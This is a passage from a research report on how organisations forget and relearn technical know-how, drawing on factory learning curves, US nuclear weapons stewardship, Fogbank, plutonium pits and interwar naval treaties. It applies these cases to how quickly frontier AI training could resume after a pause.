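| Thompson | Liberty shipyards | 0.94 to 0.97, perhaps 1 | 11 to 23 months, perhaps no loss |
| Benkard | Lockheed L-1011 | 0.952 to 0.960 | 14 to 17 months |
| Levitt and colleagues | Car plant | 0.72 to 0.86 | 2.1 to 4.5 months |

The plant passed its knowledge to a completely new crew in a week, so it's hard to believe that it would lose half of that knowledge within a few months. Allowing for forgetting hardly improved the model's fit, and production never stopped for long enough to test it. Defects were about 6% higher on Mondays, which hints at real forgetting, but Mondays may be bad for other reasons. The estimate of such rapid loss is probably mostly an artefact of fitting the equation to a plant that was running steadily. That is also a reason to be suspicious of the 1990 figure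 for the shipyards.

### Do the numbers apply to AI training?

None of these organisations stopped production for years. Lockheed built at least four planes even in its worst year, and the car plant produced throughout the year. If production stopped for ten years, the equation with a λ of 0.96 would shrink a stock of 112 planes' worth of experience to less than one plane's worth. It would then predict that Lockheed needed more labour to build a plane than it needed for its first L-1011, even if it had kept all the drawings, the tools and the records of what had gone wrong. A constant λ may describe a slump reasonably well, but it can't be right for a decade of no production. Programmes that restarted after long dormancy are better evidence on that.

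The Lockheed figures also fit AI companies badly while they are still training models. Suppose a company does one frontier run a year and keeps 61% of its experience from each year to the next. Its stock of experience could never exceed about 2.6 runs:

1 + 0.61 + 0.61² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.61) ≈ 2.6

With Benkard's value of b, the labour needed to repeat a run would never fall by more than 45%. Alex Paino of OpenAI guessed that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4, which implies a much bigger saving unless fewer than 20 people built the original. Some of that saving would come from better chips and public software, but the guess still suggests that OpenAI keeps much of what it learns in forms that last longer than a Lockheed worker's experience did.

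There's a good reason to expect this. Benkard distinguishes labour-intensive industries, where workers get better by repeating a task, from capital-intensive ones such as chemicals and semiconductors, where engineers study the output and keep adjusting the process. Frontier training is closer to the capital-intensive kind. Meta's automatic test for faulty chips and OpenAI's fix for the GPT-4.5 bug work much like the changes that helped the car plant's second shift.

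But some features of AI training suggest that its know-how would fade faster. Benkard thinks Lockheed forgot quickly partly because its workers repeated some tasks only rarely, and labs do frontier runs much less often than Lockheed built airliners. An engineer's sense of which jumps in the loss will settle by themselves might fade at least as fast as an assembly worker's skill. A long pause would also cause more turnover than any of these studies covered. The car plant's new workers joined a factory that was already running, with an experienced shift to watch and managers who knew the process. Twenty years into a pause, there might be no experienced staff left to learn from, and the old software might not run on the available machines.

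It makes more sense to divide know-how into a part that lasts and a part that decays. If p is the share held in code, records and equipment that people can still use, and t is the length of the pause in months, the share remaining is:

p + (1 − p) × λ^t

The value of λ makes a big difference for a one-year pause, after which 3% of the perishable part would be left if λ were 0.75 and 61% if it were 0.96. It makes almost no difference for a ten-year pause, because every λ from 0.75 to 0.97 leaves less than 3%. The amount of know-how left after a long pause therefore depends almost entirely on p, unless Thompson's lowest estimate is right and organisations forget nothing.

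## What happened to nuclear weapons expertise after testing stopped?

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Until then, physicists at its two design laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, had learned by designing new devices and detonating them in the Nevada desert. By late 2026 the laboratories had gone 34 years without a test, far longer than any interruption in the factory studies. They were still responsible for keeping thousands of warheads working.

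In 1995, early in that interruption, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that a long enough break in designing and making nuclear weapons could partly "uninvent" them. MacKenzie reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

### The uninvention argument

Prominent American defence scholars had compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted this for explicit knowledge. But skills fade without practice, and they can die out if the people who have them don't teach successors. Without complete instructions to follow, recovering a lost skill may be as hard as acquiring it was the first time. If making a bomb depends on such skills, a country that stopped for about two generations would have to reinvent some of what it once knew to rebuild its old weapons, even if it had drawings and surviving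 parts.

They were in effect claiming that p, the share of know-how that lasts, is well below 1 even for a technology with excellent records. Whether they were right depends on how much of the knowledge needed to make a bomb is tacit.

In 1942, early in the Manhattan Project, the physics of the bomb seemed so clear that Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, thought three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the design. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. One reason was that plutonium from reactors turned out to be unsuitable for the simplest design, which fires one piece of material into another. The staff had to develop implosion instead, in which a shell of explosives squeezes the plutonium from all sides at once. They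 had to learn to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, shape a metal that hardly anyone had handled, and set off the whole shell almost simultaneously.

That shows that nuclear physics alone wasn't enough, but some of the missing knowledge may have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. Countries that started with information from Los Alamos provide a better test.

### Copying a bomb

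Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, spied for the Soviet Union and gave it a detailed description and diagram of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists decided to copy the bomb because that seemed safer than using their own design, but they still needed four years. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, was asked why he wanted as many as 70 people for the design centre, and he ended up needing many times that number. He later said his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

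Britain had experienced people as well as information. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and after the United States ended cooperation in 1946, they helped write a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. The explosive castings shrank unevenly, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. The team also changed the core of the design because it thought the American method of assembly was unsafe for a bomber taking off. The first plan for Britain's atomic research establishment had assumed fewer than 400 staff, including those working on reactors. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them on weapons.

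MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled approximate dates for each programme, which give these durations:

| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | Years taken | Further years to a hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 3 |

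Every country that built an atomic bomb after the United States took longer to do it. However, they all had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually took far more people and money than designing the bomb. Nobody knows how long the design would have taken if the material had been ready, and some governments were in less of a hurry than others. The hydrogen bomb fits the argument about tacit knowledge less well, since three of the four later countries went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States did. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that tacit knowledge may matter more for the first bomb than for later improvements.

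Livermore is a useful comparison because it didn't have to produce its own fissile material. When it opened in 1952, cleared staff could read the Los Alamos files, but few of them had designed a weapon. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed so badly that the tower holding one of the devices was left standing. It had no successful test until March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, and both failed devices used an unusual uranium compound for the core. Other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, including those by countries that copied earlier designs, so the problem may have been less inexperience itself than trying something new without experience.

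Later weapons programmes could buy much of what the early ones had to make. According to US officials, Pakistan received a proven Chinese design, yet it took several years to master implosion. Iraq bought furnaces, high-speed cameras, a press suitable for shaping explosives, and computer programs relevant to weapons. Its programme began in about the mid-1970s and still had not produced a bomb by 1991. One reason was a shortage of skilled people. Another was that Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which left it with the harder task of enriching uranium.

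In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis draws on many of the same cases. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, which could give other governments time to respond. He also points out that skills can stop being tacit. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with a gift for making it work. Later, laboratories could buy a machine that did it.

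### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers relied on simulation programs of 100,000 to a million lines of code but didn't trust them completely. One said the programs explained 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only 50%. Designers considered a prediction of the energy released by an explosion pretty good if it came within 25% of the actual figure. Measurements couldn't settle every doubt, because the explosion destroyed nearby sensors almost at once, and instruments inside the bomb would have stopped it from working.

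Designers relied on what they called judgement to decide which approximations to trust and whether small flaws in finished parts mattered. Factories sent Livermore 150 to 200 questions a month about nicks and scratches on the parts of each weapon system. One designer tried to put all this judgement into a classified textbook but couldn't. A new designer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty.

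Many people at the laboratories were then arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a motive to stress how much they learned from testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi considered this objection and replied that the minority who favoured a ban also acknowledged the role of judgement, and that the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the programs, didn't claim that the programs were enough. A harder problem is that most of the designers had worked on compact, efficient weapons that were close to the point of failure. Larger, simpler bombs leave more room for error, so it is less certain that designing them requires judgement.

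The two sociologists also conceded that everyone now knows a bomb is possible, so a country starting again wouldn't give up after early failures. The nuclear power industry would preserve many of the skills for handling plutonium and uranium, and makers of conventional weapons would preserve some of those needed to shape explosions. Someone who obtained the nuclear material might also find a cruder method that needed less skill. Their remaining claim is that the loss of tacit knowledge would slow rearmament enough for others to notice it. Later writing on disarmament took up the idea. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

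Their most worrying evidence comes from an earlier break in US testing, which lasted three years from 1958. Veterans recalled that people began to trust the simulations more during that time, especially as senior staff left. After testing resumed, an underground test showed that designers had badly underestimated how the decay of tritium, a radioactive gas used to strengthen the explosion, affected ageing warheads. Until they could test again, the staff had little way of finding out that they had become more confident without becoming more accurate.

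### Stockpile stewardship

Stockpile stewardship, the programme that replaced testing, grew out of a two-day meeting in May 1993. Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, invited the heads of the weapons laboratories to explain why they needed more tests, and three independent physicists to argue against testing. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who later interviewed ten people who were there, describes the meeting in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*. Late on the second day, one laboratory director said that the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without tests if they received as much money as they had for testing. The government agreed. The programme's initial budget was $4.5 billion a year, and by about 2015 it was spending more than $8 billion a year.

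Besides producing data, designing and testing weapons had trained each new generation of laboratory staff, according to *Representing Time* (McNamara 2002), a study based on fieldwork at Los Alamos. Preparing one device took from six months to five years and brought together physicists, engineers, machinists and technicians. Because several projects overlapped, someone was always using each necessary skill, and novices learned by joining in. Staff gained confidence more from trying new ideas and seeing them work than from repeatedly exploding weapons already in service. Newer warheads used to replace old ones after 15 to 20 years. When testing stopped, the laboratories also lost the orders for new weapons and had to vouch for old ones indefinitely.

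Under stockpile stewardship, weapons scientists rely heavily on supercomputer simulations, which they compare with data from past tests. They also do experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. At one Los Alamos facility, staff use explosives to implode mock weapon parts, with another metal in place of plutonium, and take X-ray images of the implosion. Teams in Nevada experiment on plutonium underground. At Livermore, physicists use the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser, to compress and heat small capsules of fusion fuel. Other staff inspect warheads from the stockpile and test their parts for signs of ageing, which is known as surveillance.

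The experiments let designers discover errors in their predictions. In 2012 the Department of Energy complained that the laser was producing less energy than the simulations had predicted. The laser's former director had expected it to achieve ignition, meaning that the fusion would release more energy than the laser put in, by the end of that year. It did so in December 2022. The error shows that an experienced laboratory with some of the world's best computers can be badly overconfident about physics related to weapons, and that experiments can reveal this without a nuclear test. It doesn't show that the weapons themselves are unreliable, since the experiments used a fuel capsule and not a warhead.

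But some experiments are rare. *The knowledge issue* (2026), an issue of Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine, reports that in September 2025 one facility took rapid images of plutonium in motion for the first time since 2007. One of the lead scientists had been working on the experiment since 2016. Another test, using mock weapon parts, took eight years to complete. Novices once saw several nuclear tests a year, but now they might wait much of a decade for one important experiment of a particular kind.

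The laboratories also tried to record what older staff knew, through archives and interviews with people about to retire. The Department of Energy's *Rec. 93-6 Maintaining Access to Nuclear Weapons Expertise* lists letters and plans from December 1993, when a federal safety board told the department to act, to April 1999, when the board closed the matter. According to a letter from the Department of Energy (1994), the first plan focused on keeping the ability to dismantle, modify, assemble and test weapons safely. Records have proved useful, and Los Alamos still consults those of a closed Colorado plant that made the plutonium cores of thousands of warheads.

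Finding the right record is also difficult. Los Alamos National Laboratory has been building a search tool for its classified files. For the first version, staff had to interview weapons experts and map how their concepts fitted together. One manager calculated that cataloguing everything by hand would take one person about 2,000 years. The laboratory now uses language models to summarise and index the files, and researchers can search more than two million documents through a chatbot. The chatbot returns passages from documents instead of writing its own general answer, so it can't supply knowledge that nobody wrote down.

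The laboratories also relied on mentoring and, later, on exercises in which teams designed new warheads without building them. *Without Testing* (Martz, 2014), an account from inside Los Alamos, shows the reason for these exercises. After the Cold War, the United States had closed factories, stopped testing and agreed not to develop new weapons, but it might one day need different ones. Designers who only looked after old warheads would get little practice at designing.

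Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer and one of the three physicists who argued for a test ban at O'Leary's meeting, thought the laboratories should take a simpler approach and replace old weapons with identical copies, roughly as Russia later did. Everyone could then rely on designs that had already worked. Under stewardship, each refurbishment moves a weapon a little further from the tested version, and the laboratories depend on expert judgement to decide whether the changes matter.

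Kidder's approach needs less judgement from designers but more from factory workers. MacKenzie and Spinardi had heard that specifications were never exact enough to guarantee an identical product. Suppliers close, safety rules ban old materials, and workers fill gaps in the instructions without recording how. The United States struggled, for example, to make Fogbank, a classified warhead material, again after a long gap.

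### Replacing the workforce

Congress was worried enough about the weapons workforce to set up the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually known as the Chiles Commission after its chairman, a retired admiral. It found that the workforce was ageing and that successors needed to be recruited and trained while there were still veterans to teach them. The eight members, who were unanimous in their recommendations, included Sidney Drell, another of the physicists who had argued in 1993 that more tests were unnecessary, so concern about losing expertise wasn't confined to people who wanted to resume testing.

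Later reviews reached different conclusions. The Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001) reported deep problems with morale and staffing, missed deadlines and growing deficiencies in the factories. *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005), from Congress's auditors at GAO, judged that the contractors' efforts to recruit and keep people with critical skills were generally effective. Even so, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Preserving a Nuclear Workforce* reports that the Pentagon's acquisition chief appointed Admiral Chiles to lead a task force that would build on the 1999 report.

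These verdicts don't necessarily conflict, because a capable physicist can fill a post without having the experience of the person who left it. Someone who joined a laboratory at 27 and finished ten years of training just as testing ended would be 71 in 2026. Los Alamos, at least, doesn't seem to be short of recruits. More than 1,000 graduate students worked there in fiscal year 2025, though not all of them on weapons. In the laboratory's 2026 magazine, the technical lead for the search tool says that most of the people who created its eighty years of information are gone. The magazine is meant to celebrate the laboratory's work, and it doesn't measure how well the present staff could do their predecessors' jobs.

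### Did the expertise disappear or change?

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist who works at Los Alamos, gave a more optimistic answer than MacKenzie and Spinardi. In his account, weapons expertise had always been spread over many specialties, and it changed form after testing ended instead of vanishing. Surveillance of old warheads, for example, became more important. The anthropologist Joseph Masco, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, similarly describes weapons scientists turning into gerontologists who study how bombs age. They had less reason to study aging during the Cold War, because new warheads regularly replaced old ones.

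Sims also reports that when Los Alamos began work on a new warhead design, its designers and engineers were no longer used to working together closely, but they successfully relearned how. This is good evidence that a team can rebuild working relationships while some experienced members remain. It's weaker evidence that the team could still design a weapon that works, since nobody tested the new design with a nuclear explosion.

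Gusterson, who began his fieldwork at Livermore in 1987, describes three generations of weapons designers. The first invented the weapons, and the second refined them and learned through tests, which also established whom to trust. The third has had to learn from simulations, smaller experiments and older designers. In his Institute for Advanced Study essay, he is struck by how quickly Livermore adapted. Within a decade it went from insisting that tests were essential to saying they weren't, and it found new ways to train novices and rank their judgement.

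Designers told Gusterson they were very confident in the weapons because the experiments agreed with the simulations and the experts agreed with one another. Gusterson isn't sure how much this proves. He remembers a senior designer comparing an inexperienced colleague using a simulation program to a drunk driver who wrongly believes his judgement is excellent. If the third generation of designers has lost some of the second's judgement, agreement among its members wouldn't reveal the loss.

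Sims has the stronger argument about maintenance. The laboratories have maintained their warheads for more than thirty years, recruited new staff and learned things about how warheads age that their predecessors didn't know. But the original claim was mostly about making weapons again after about two generations without designing or producing any, and the United States hasn't tried that. It stopped testing a little over one generation ago and has continued weapons work throughout.

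### What carries over to AI

Stewardship had unusually strong support. A rich government funded it for decades, gave the staff a permanent mission and let them keep experimenting, even though it had ended nuclear tests, cancelled orders for new weapons and closed factories. A training pause would not guarantee similar funding. If former frontier engineers had to find other jobs, more of their expertise would probably disappear than the weapons laboratories lost. The nuclear record suggests that the engineers could keep much of it if governments paid them to maintain old training systems and practise on smaller runs.

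The laboratories also kept the warheads and the data from past tests. An AI company could keep its software, logs and trained models, which would be easier to learn from than a warhead. An engineer could run an old model as often as she likes, or load a saved checkpoint and repeat a short stretch of training to see whether the results match. That would need far less computation than a full training run, so a pause agreement might well allow it.

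Frontier AI also has far more experts. The United States had perhaps fifty to eighty fully trained weapons designers at any one time, whereas Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI research. Training on tens of thousands of chips is also so new that few of today's experts can have done it for ten years. They must have learned it faster than weapons designers learned their work, and their successors presumably could too, especially with good records.

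A state that broke out of a pause would have one big advantage over the stewards of nuclear weapons: it could test. Without explosive tests, a weapons designer may hold a mistaken belief for an entire career. A team that resumed frontier training would start to see its mistakes in the training loss within hours or days, though some would take months to show up. Overconfidence of the kind that grew between 1958 and 1961 wouldn't last, but it could still be expensive if the team committed a whole cluster to a bad design.

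The historical bomb programmes are a poor guide to how long it would take to relearn frontier AI training. They took three to nine years, but that includes the time needed to produce plutonium or uranium, and a state that kept its AI chips would already have the equivalent. No country has ever had the material and the old drawings but no experienced designers, which would be a much closer match.

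Stewardship also has an easier goal than a state that broke a training pause would have. Stewardship has to keep old designs working, while the state would probably want a model better than any that existed when the pause began. Livermore in 1953 was closer to that situation. It was working on a new design, and it had access to the records, many talented physicists and material from the national stock. It still needed about two and a half years to produce a successful test, even though the experienced designers at Los Alamos were still working and gave it some technical help.

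## How long did dormant weapons and industrial programmes take to restart?

Restart time, the time from the decision to revive a dormant programme to its first acceptable product or test, depends on more than how long the programme was idle. In September 1961, after nearly three years without a nuclear test, the United States carried one out ten days after President Kennedy ordered it. In 2000, after a gap of about a decade, it decided to resume making Fogbank, a classified warhead material, but took eight years to produce usable material. Lost know-how can delay a restart, but a missing factory or a stricter safety rule can delay it just as long.

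### Nuclear testing

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a ban. At a meeting on 10 July 1961, Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that tests would resume. The first took place on 1 September, less than eight weeks later, and more than fifty others followed by early November. One of them, sixteen weeks after the meeting, was the 50-megaton Tsar Bomba, the most powerful bomb ever exploded. Its designers worked very fast, but they reused a casing from a 1950s project, and the Soviet laboratories had kept designing weapons throughout the moratorium.

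Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place in Nevada ten days later. American designers had also kept working, and crews had continued to dig tunnels at the test site for experiments with ordinary explosives. If the test teams had forgotten as fast as Lockheed's airliner workers, they would have lost three quarters of their experience in those 34 months and could hardly have been ready so quickly.

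The early Nevada tests were small, however. The United States didn't start testing larger weapons over the Pacific until 25 April 1962, more than seven months after Kennedy's first order. Those tests needed ships, aircraft and an island base, and Kennedy hesitated for months before approving them. The laboratories and most of the experts were the same as in September 1961, so lost skill can't explain much of the extra delay.

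The Soviet Union also had the advantage of choosing when to resume testing. Kennedy complained in a March 1962 broadcast that a free society can't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that may never happen. After the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, the United States paid to keep a Pacific base ready for many years in case the treaty collapsed.

American readiness is much lower now. A 1993 presidential directive requires the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons programme, to be able to conduct a nuclear test within 24 to 36 months. In its plan for fiscal year 2018, NNSA estimated that it would need 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented test and 60 months for a test to develop a new capability. A simple test, with waivers and simplified procedures, would take 6 to 10 months, about a quarter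 as long as a fully instrumented one.

Developing weapons the old way would take more than one explosive test. Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, cites an average of six for each new American model and up to 22 for a French one.

President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Some people took him to mean nuclear explosions and others missile tests, a confusion Lewis and Stein (2025) discuss in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, said at the time that preparing a contained underground explosion would take at least 36 months. In February 2026, an NNSA memo listed the agency's next steps on testing as "TBD", according to Liang (2026) in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*.

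All these figures are untested forecasts, but the Nevada site is still active. On 30 September 2026 NNSA set off a chemical explosion underground there to improve its methods of detecting small nuclear tests, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA Conducts Nonproliferation Experiment to Strengthen America's Nuclear Explosion Detection Capabilities* (2026). Work like this gives crews practice at preparing and firing an underground experiment, but not at measuring a nuclear explosion.

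### Fogbank

Fogbank, a material used in the W76 submarine-launched warhead, is the best-known case of a government apparently forgetting how to make something. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, and the government then closed and dismantled the production line. When NNSA began planning in 2000 to refurbish the W76, it needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), NNSA had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew the work had retired or left. The only remaining equipment was a pilot plant that could make small quantities for tests.

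NNSA recognised the danger and made a sensible plan to open a new plant in March 2005 and spend two years relearning the process before it needed the material in quantity. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant, and NNSA would consider developing a substitute.

The new plant opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed over safety guidelines. Late in the project, NNSA demanded stricter ones, which meant installing equipment that could withstand earthquakes and severe weather.

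After 2003, NNSA moved the pilot plant's funding to other warheads. Work resumed in 2004, and staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, but they did less of this work than NNSA had intended. NNSA had dropped the substitute early on, partly because it was confident it could remake a material it had made before, although its review of an earlier refurbishment had warned against that assumption.

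In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It started an emergency effort called Code Blue, which gave the problem priority at the laboratories and factories. NNSA still missed its September deadline for the first refurbished warhead. Y-12 began producing good Fogbank in the spring of 2008, and the first warhead followed in September 2008, a year late. The Fogbank problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby.

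TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes Los Alamos's account of the fault, published in the laboratory's journal in 2009. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their Fogbank was purer than the original, and the warhead needed the impurity. They had to change the process to put it back. The original workers apparently didn't know that the impurity mattered, so better record-keeping might not have helped.

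NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In a statement in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said that it had needed to create a production line from nothing, and that retirements had merely complicated the task. NNSA had an obvious motive to say this, but GAO also found that the plant's late opening matched the delay to the warhead almost exactly.

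About two of the eight years passed between the opening of the new plant and the first good Fogbank, as long as NNSA had allowed for relearning. The emergency effort took up the second of those years, with a working plant and the laboratories' full attention. Most of the other six years went on planning, finding money and building. Y-12 had little recent experience of building factories, so some of that time may also reflect lost know-how, though not about how to make Fogbank.

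### Plutonium pits

A pit is the plutonium core of a warhead. At times during the Cold War, the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made more than a thousand pits a year. It stopped production in 1989 amid safety and environmental problems. In 1996 the Department of Energy decided to set up limited production at Los Alamos. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023), the laboratory produced its first pit certified for the stockpile in 2007, eleven years after the decision.

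Los Alamos started from a better position than Y-12 did with Fogbank. Its plutonium building was still open, and its staff had long made small numbers of pits for nuclear tests. Rocky Flats had also kept thorough records. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of reports, laboratory notebooks, drawings and welding procedures in a vault in Denver. Los Alamos announced in 2003 that it had made a pit that met the specifications. It then took four more years to certify pits for use, because it had to show without a nuclear test that a pit from a new production line would work as well as one from Rocky Flats. More than a third of the restart time therefore came after the staff could make a pit.

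*Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that Los Alamos made 31 plutonium pits between 2007 and 2011. The lab then stopped because the government had the number it wanted. In 2018 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) adopted a plan to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, both by 2030. By 2021 NNSA's acting head expected to reach the combined 80 a year only between 2032 and 2035. The first newly certified pit came in late 2024, six years after the plan was adopted.

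In April 2026 the Energy Secretary told Congress that Los Alamos had "just begun" pit production (Salem 2026, *EnergySec*). He wanted 100 pits in total during the administration, which ends in January 2029, and, if possible, a rate of 80 a year by 2030. A law required at least 10 pits in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether NNSA had complied, a spokesman declined to answer, saying the information was classified.

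Liang gives September 2035 as the expected completion date for the Savannah River plant. In October 2026, NNSA set a baseline cost of $23.5 billion for the plant's main building (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building*, 2026). At Los Alamos, difficulty buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, delayed the installation of equipment.

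NNSA builds most things late, so all this is weak evidence of lost plutonium skills. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that delays on NNSA's major construction projects totalled 30 years by June 2025. A uranium building and a lithium plant at Y-12 were each about six years behind schedule.

There was also little need to hurry. Independent scientists who advise the government concluded in 2026 that existing pits were ageing slowly and that the changes didn't cast doubt on their current performance. Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argue in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that NNSA is now compromising safety to speed up production without good reason. If they are right, some of the earlier delay came from working more carefully.

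In November 2026, NNSA approved Y-12 to resume making binary alloy, a metal for the cases that enclose important parts of nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) describes two decades of relying on old stock. Los Alamos and Livermore checked the process and the finished metal before NNSA approved it. NNSA hasn't said how long the restart took, but the case shows that those running a programme can choose to leave it dormant if they have a stockpile.

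### Iraq after 1991

Iraq's is the only weapons programme in this section that never restarted. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it employed thousands of people to enrich uranium and design a bomb. The war and the United Nations inspectors who came afterwards destroyed most of its facilities. Saddam Hussein told his staff to hide documents and moved many nuclear scientists into related jobs in military industry to keep them together. One senior scientist buried centrifuge plans and components in his garden.

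After the American invasion in 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American and British team, searched sites and questioned the scientists. Its final report in 2004 concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, that nobody had made a concerted effort to restart it, and that Iraq's ability to do so had steadily decayed. Related jobs and hidden papers had helped some scientists keep their knowledge, but the group judged that the programme's expertise had declined over the twelve years.

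This supports the idea that a government can lose expertise even while trying to preserve it. But the group was judging a capability that nobody had used, and Iraq had lost its factories and its access to foreign suppliers as well as some of its skills. American intelligence agencies estimated in 2002 that Iraq could build a bomb within a year if it obtained the nuclear material from abroad, but would probably need until 2007 to 2009 if it had to make the material itself. They were badly wrong about whether Iraq was trying, but their estimate suggests they thought the main obstacle was obtaining nuclear material rather than design skill.

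### Battleships and submarines under treaty limits

The naval treaties between the world wars are closer to a training pause, because governments agreed to stop building something they knew how to build. Under the Washington Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers agreed not to start new battleships for ten years, and in 1930 they extended the ban to the end of 1936. Britain was allowed two exceptions, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, which it finished in 1927. Its heavy-gun and armour industries then had almost no battleship work for nine years.

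One of Britain's three makers of heavy gun mountings closed and the other two merged, leaving a single supplier. The mounting, which turns and raises the guns and feeds them ammunition, took longer to make than almost any other part of a warship. Several makers of armour plate had also merged or cut their capacity. When rearmament began, Britain couldn't make enough plate for all its new warships and bought thousands of tons from Czechoslovakia. But British armour was excellent, which suggests that the steelmakers had kept their skills, perhaps by working on other alloys, and were short of furnaces and presses.

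The gun mountings had more serious problems. Britain ordered them for the new *King George V* class in 1936, and the first ship entered service in December 1940. The navy had asked for turrets with four guns each, which it had never used before, and then cut one turret to two guns. Because of its experience in the First World War, it also wanted elaborate interlocks to stop a fire from spreading to the ammunition. When *Prince of Wales* fought the *Bismarck* in May 1941, less than two months after completion, her guns failed repeatedly, and civilian technicians were still aboard trying to fix them.

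The trouble may reflect a loss of skill, but even firms that had never stopped might have struggled with a turret of this kind. The navy's first three-gun turrets, introduced with the *Nelson* class in the 1920s, also gave years of trouble, although the industry was still large and experienced then.

Germany fared much better under a stricter ban because it evaded it. The Treaty of Versailles forbade it to have any submarines. In 1922 German shipyards set up a design office in the Netherlands, with secret support from the German navy. The office's engineers designed submarines for Turkey, Finland and Spain, supervised construction in foreign yards, and used the finished boats for trials and training. One Finnish boat, *Vesikko*, was effectively the prototype for Germany's first new class of submarines.

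German factories also began making submarine parts in secret, before the government was ready to admit it. Britain agreed on 18 June 1935 that Germany could have submarines again, and the German navy commissioned U-1 eleven days later, about five months after ordering it. U-1 was the first submarine Germany had commissioned in more than sixteen years, but German designers had been working on submarines for most of that time.

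Practice abroad had kept up the German navy's skill at designing submarines, but the navy had not tested its torpedoes' firing and depth-control mechanisms nearly enough. The torpedoes failed so often in the first months of the Second World War, and especially off Norway in 1940, that submarine crews lost confidence in them.

### Astute and plutonium-238

Britain ordered HMS *Astute*, the first of a new class of nuclear-powered attack submarine, in March 1997. The yard at Barrow was still finishing the last boat of an earlier class, but no one in Britain had taken a new submarine design through to construction for about a decade. *Astute* entered service in August 2010, more than thirteen years after it was ordered and some five years later than the government had first planned. *Vanguard*, the first boat of the previous class, had taken about seven years from order to service.

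A 2011 study by RAND, an American research organisation, blamed much of this on lost expertise. The Barrow shipyard had shed well over half its workers during the 1990s. The defence ministry had cut its own submarine specialists and handed responsibility for the design to a contractor with little experience of leading submarine design. The company was also switching to three-dimensional design software, and was slow to produce drawings the yard could use. In 2003 it brought in engineers from Electric Boat, the American submarine builder, and the programme began to recover.

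*Astute* is the strongest case here for lost know-how as a cause of delay, because the yard survived and outside experts helped so much. But the delay may also have had other causes. The government first thought of the boat as a modest improvement on an existing class, and it grew into a larger submarine with a different reactor. The contract price was also unrealistic.

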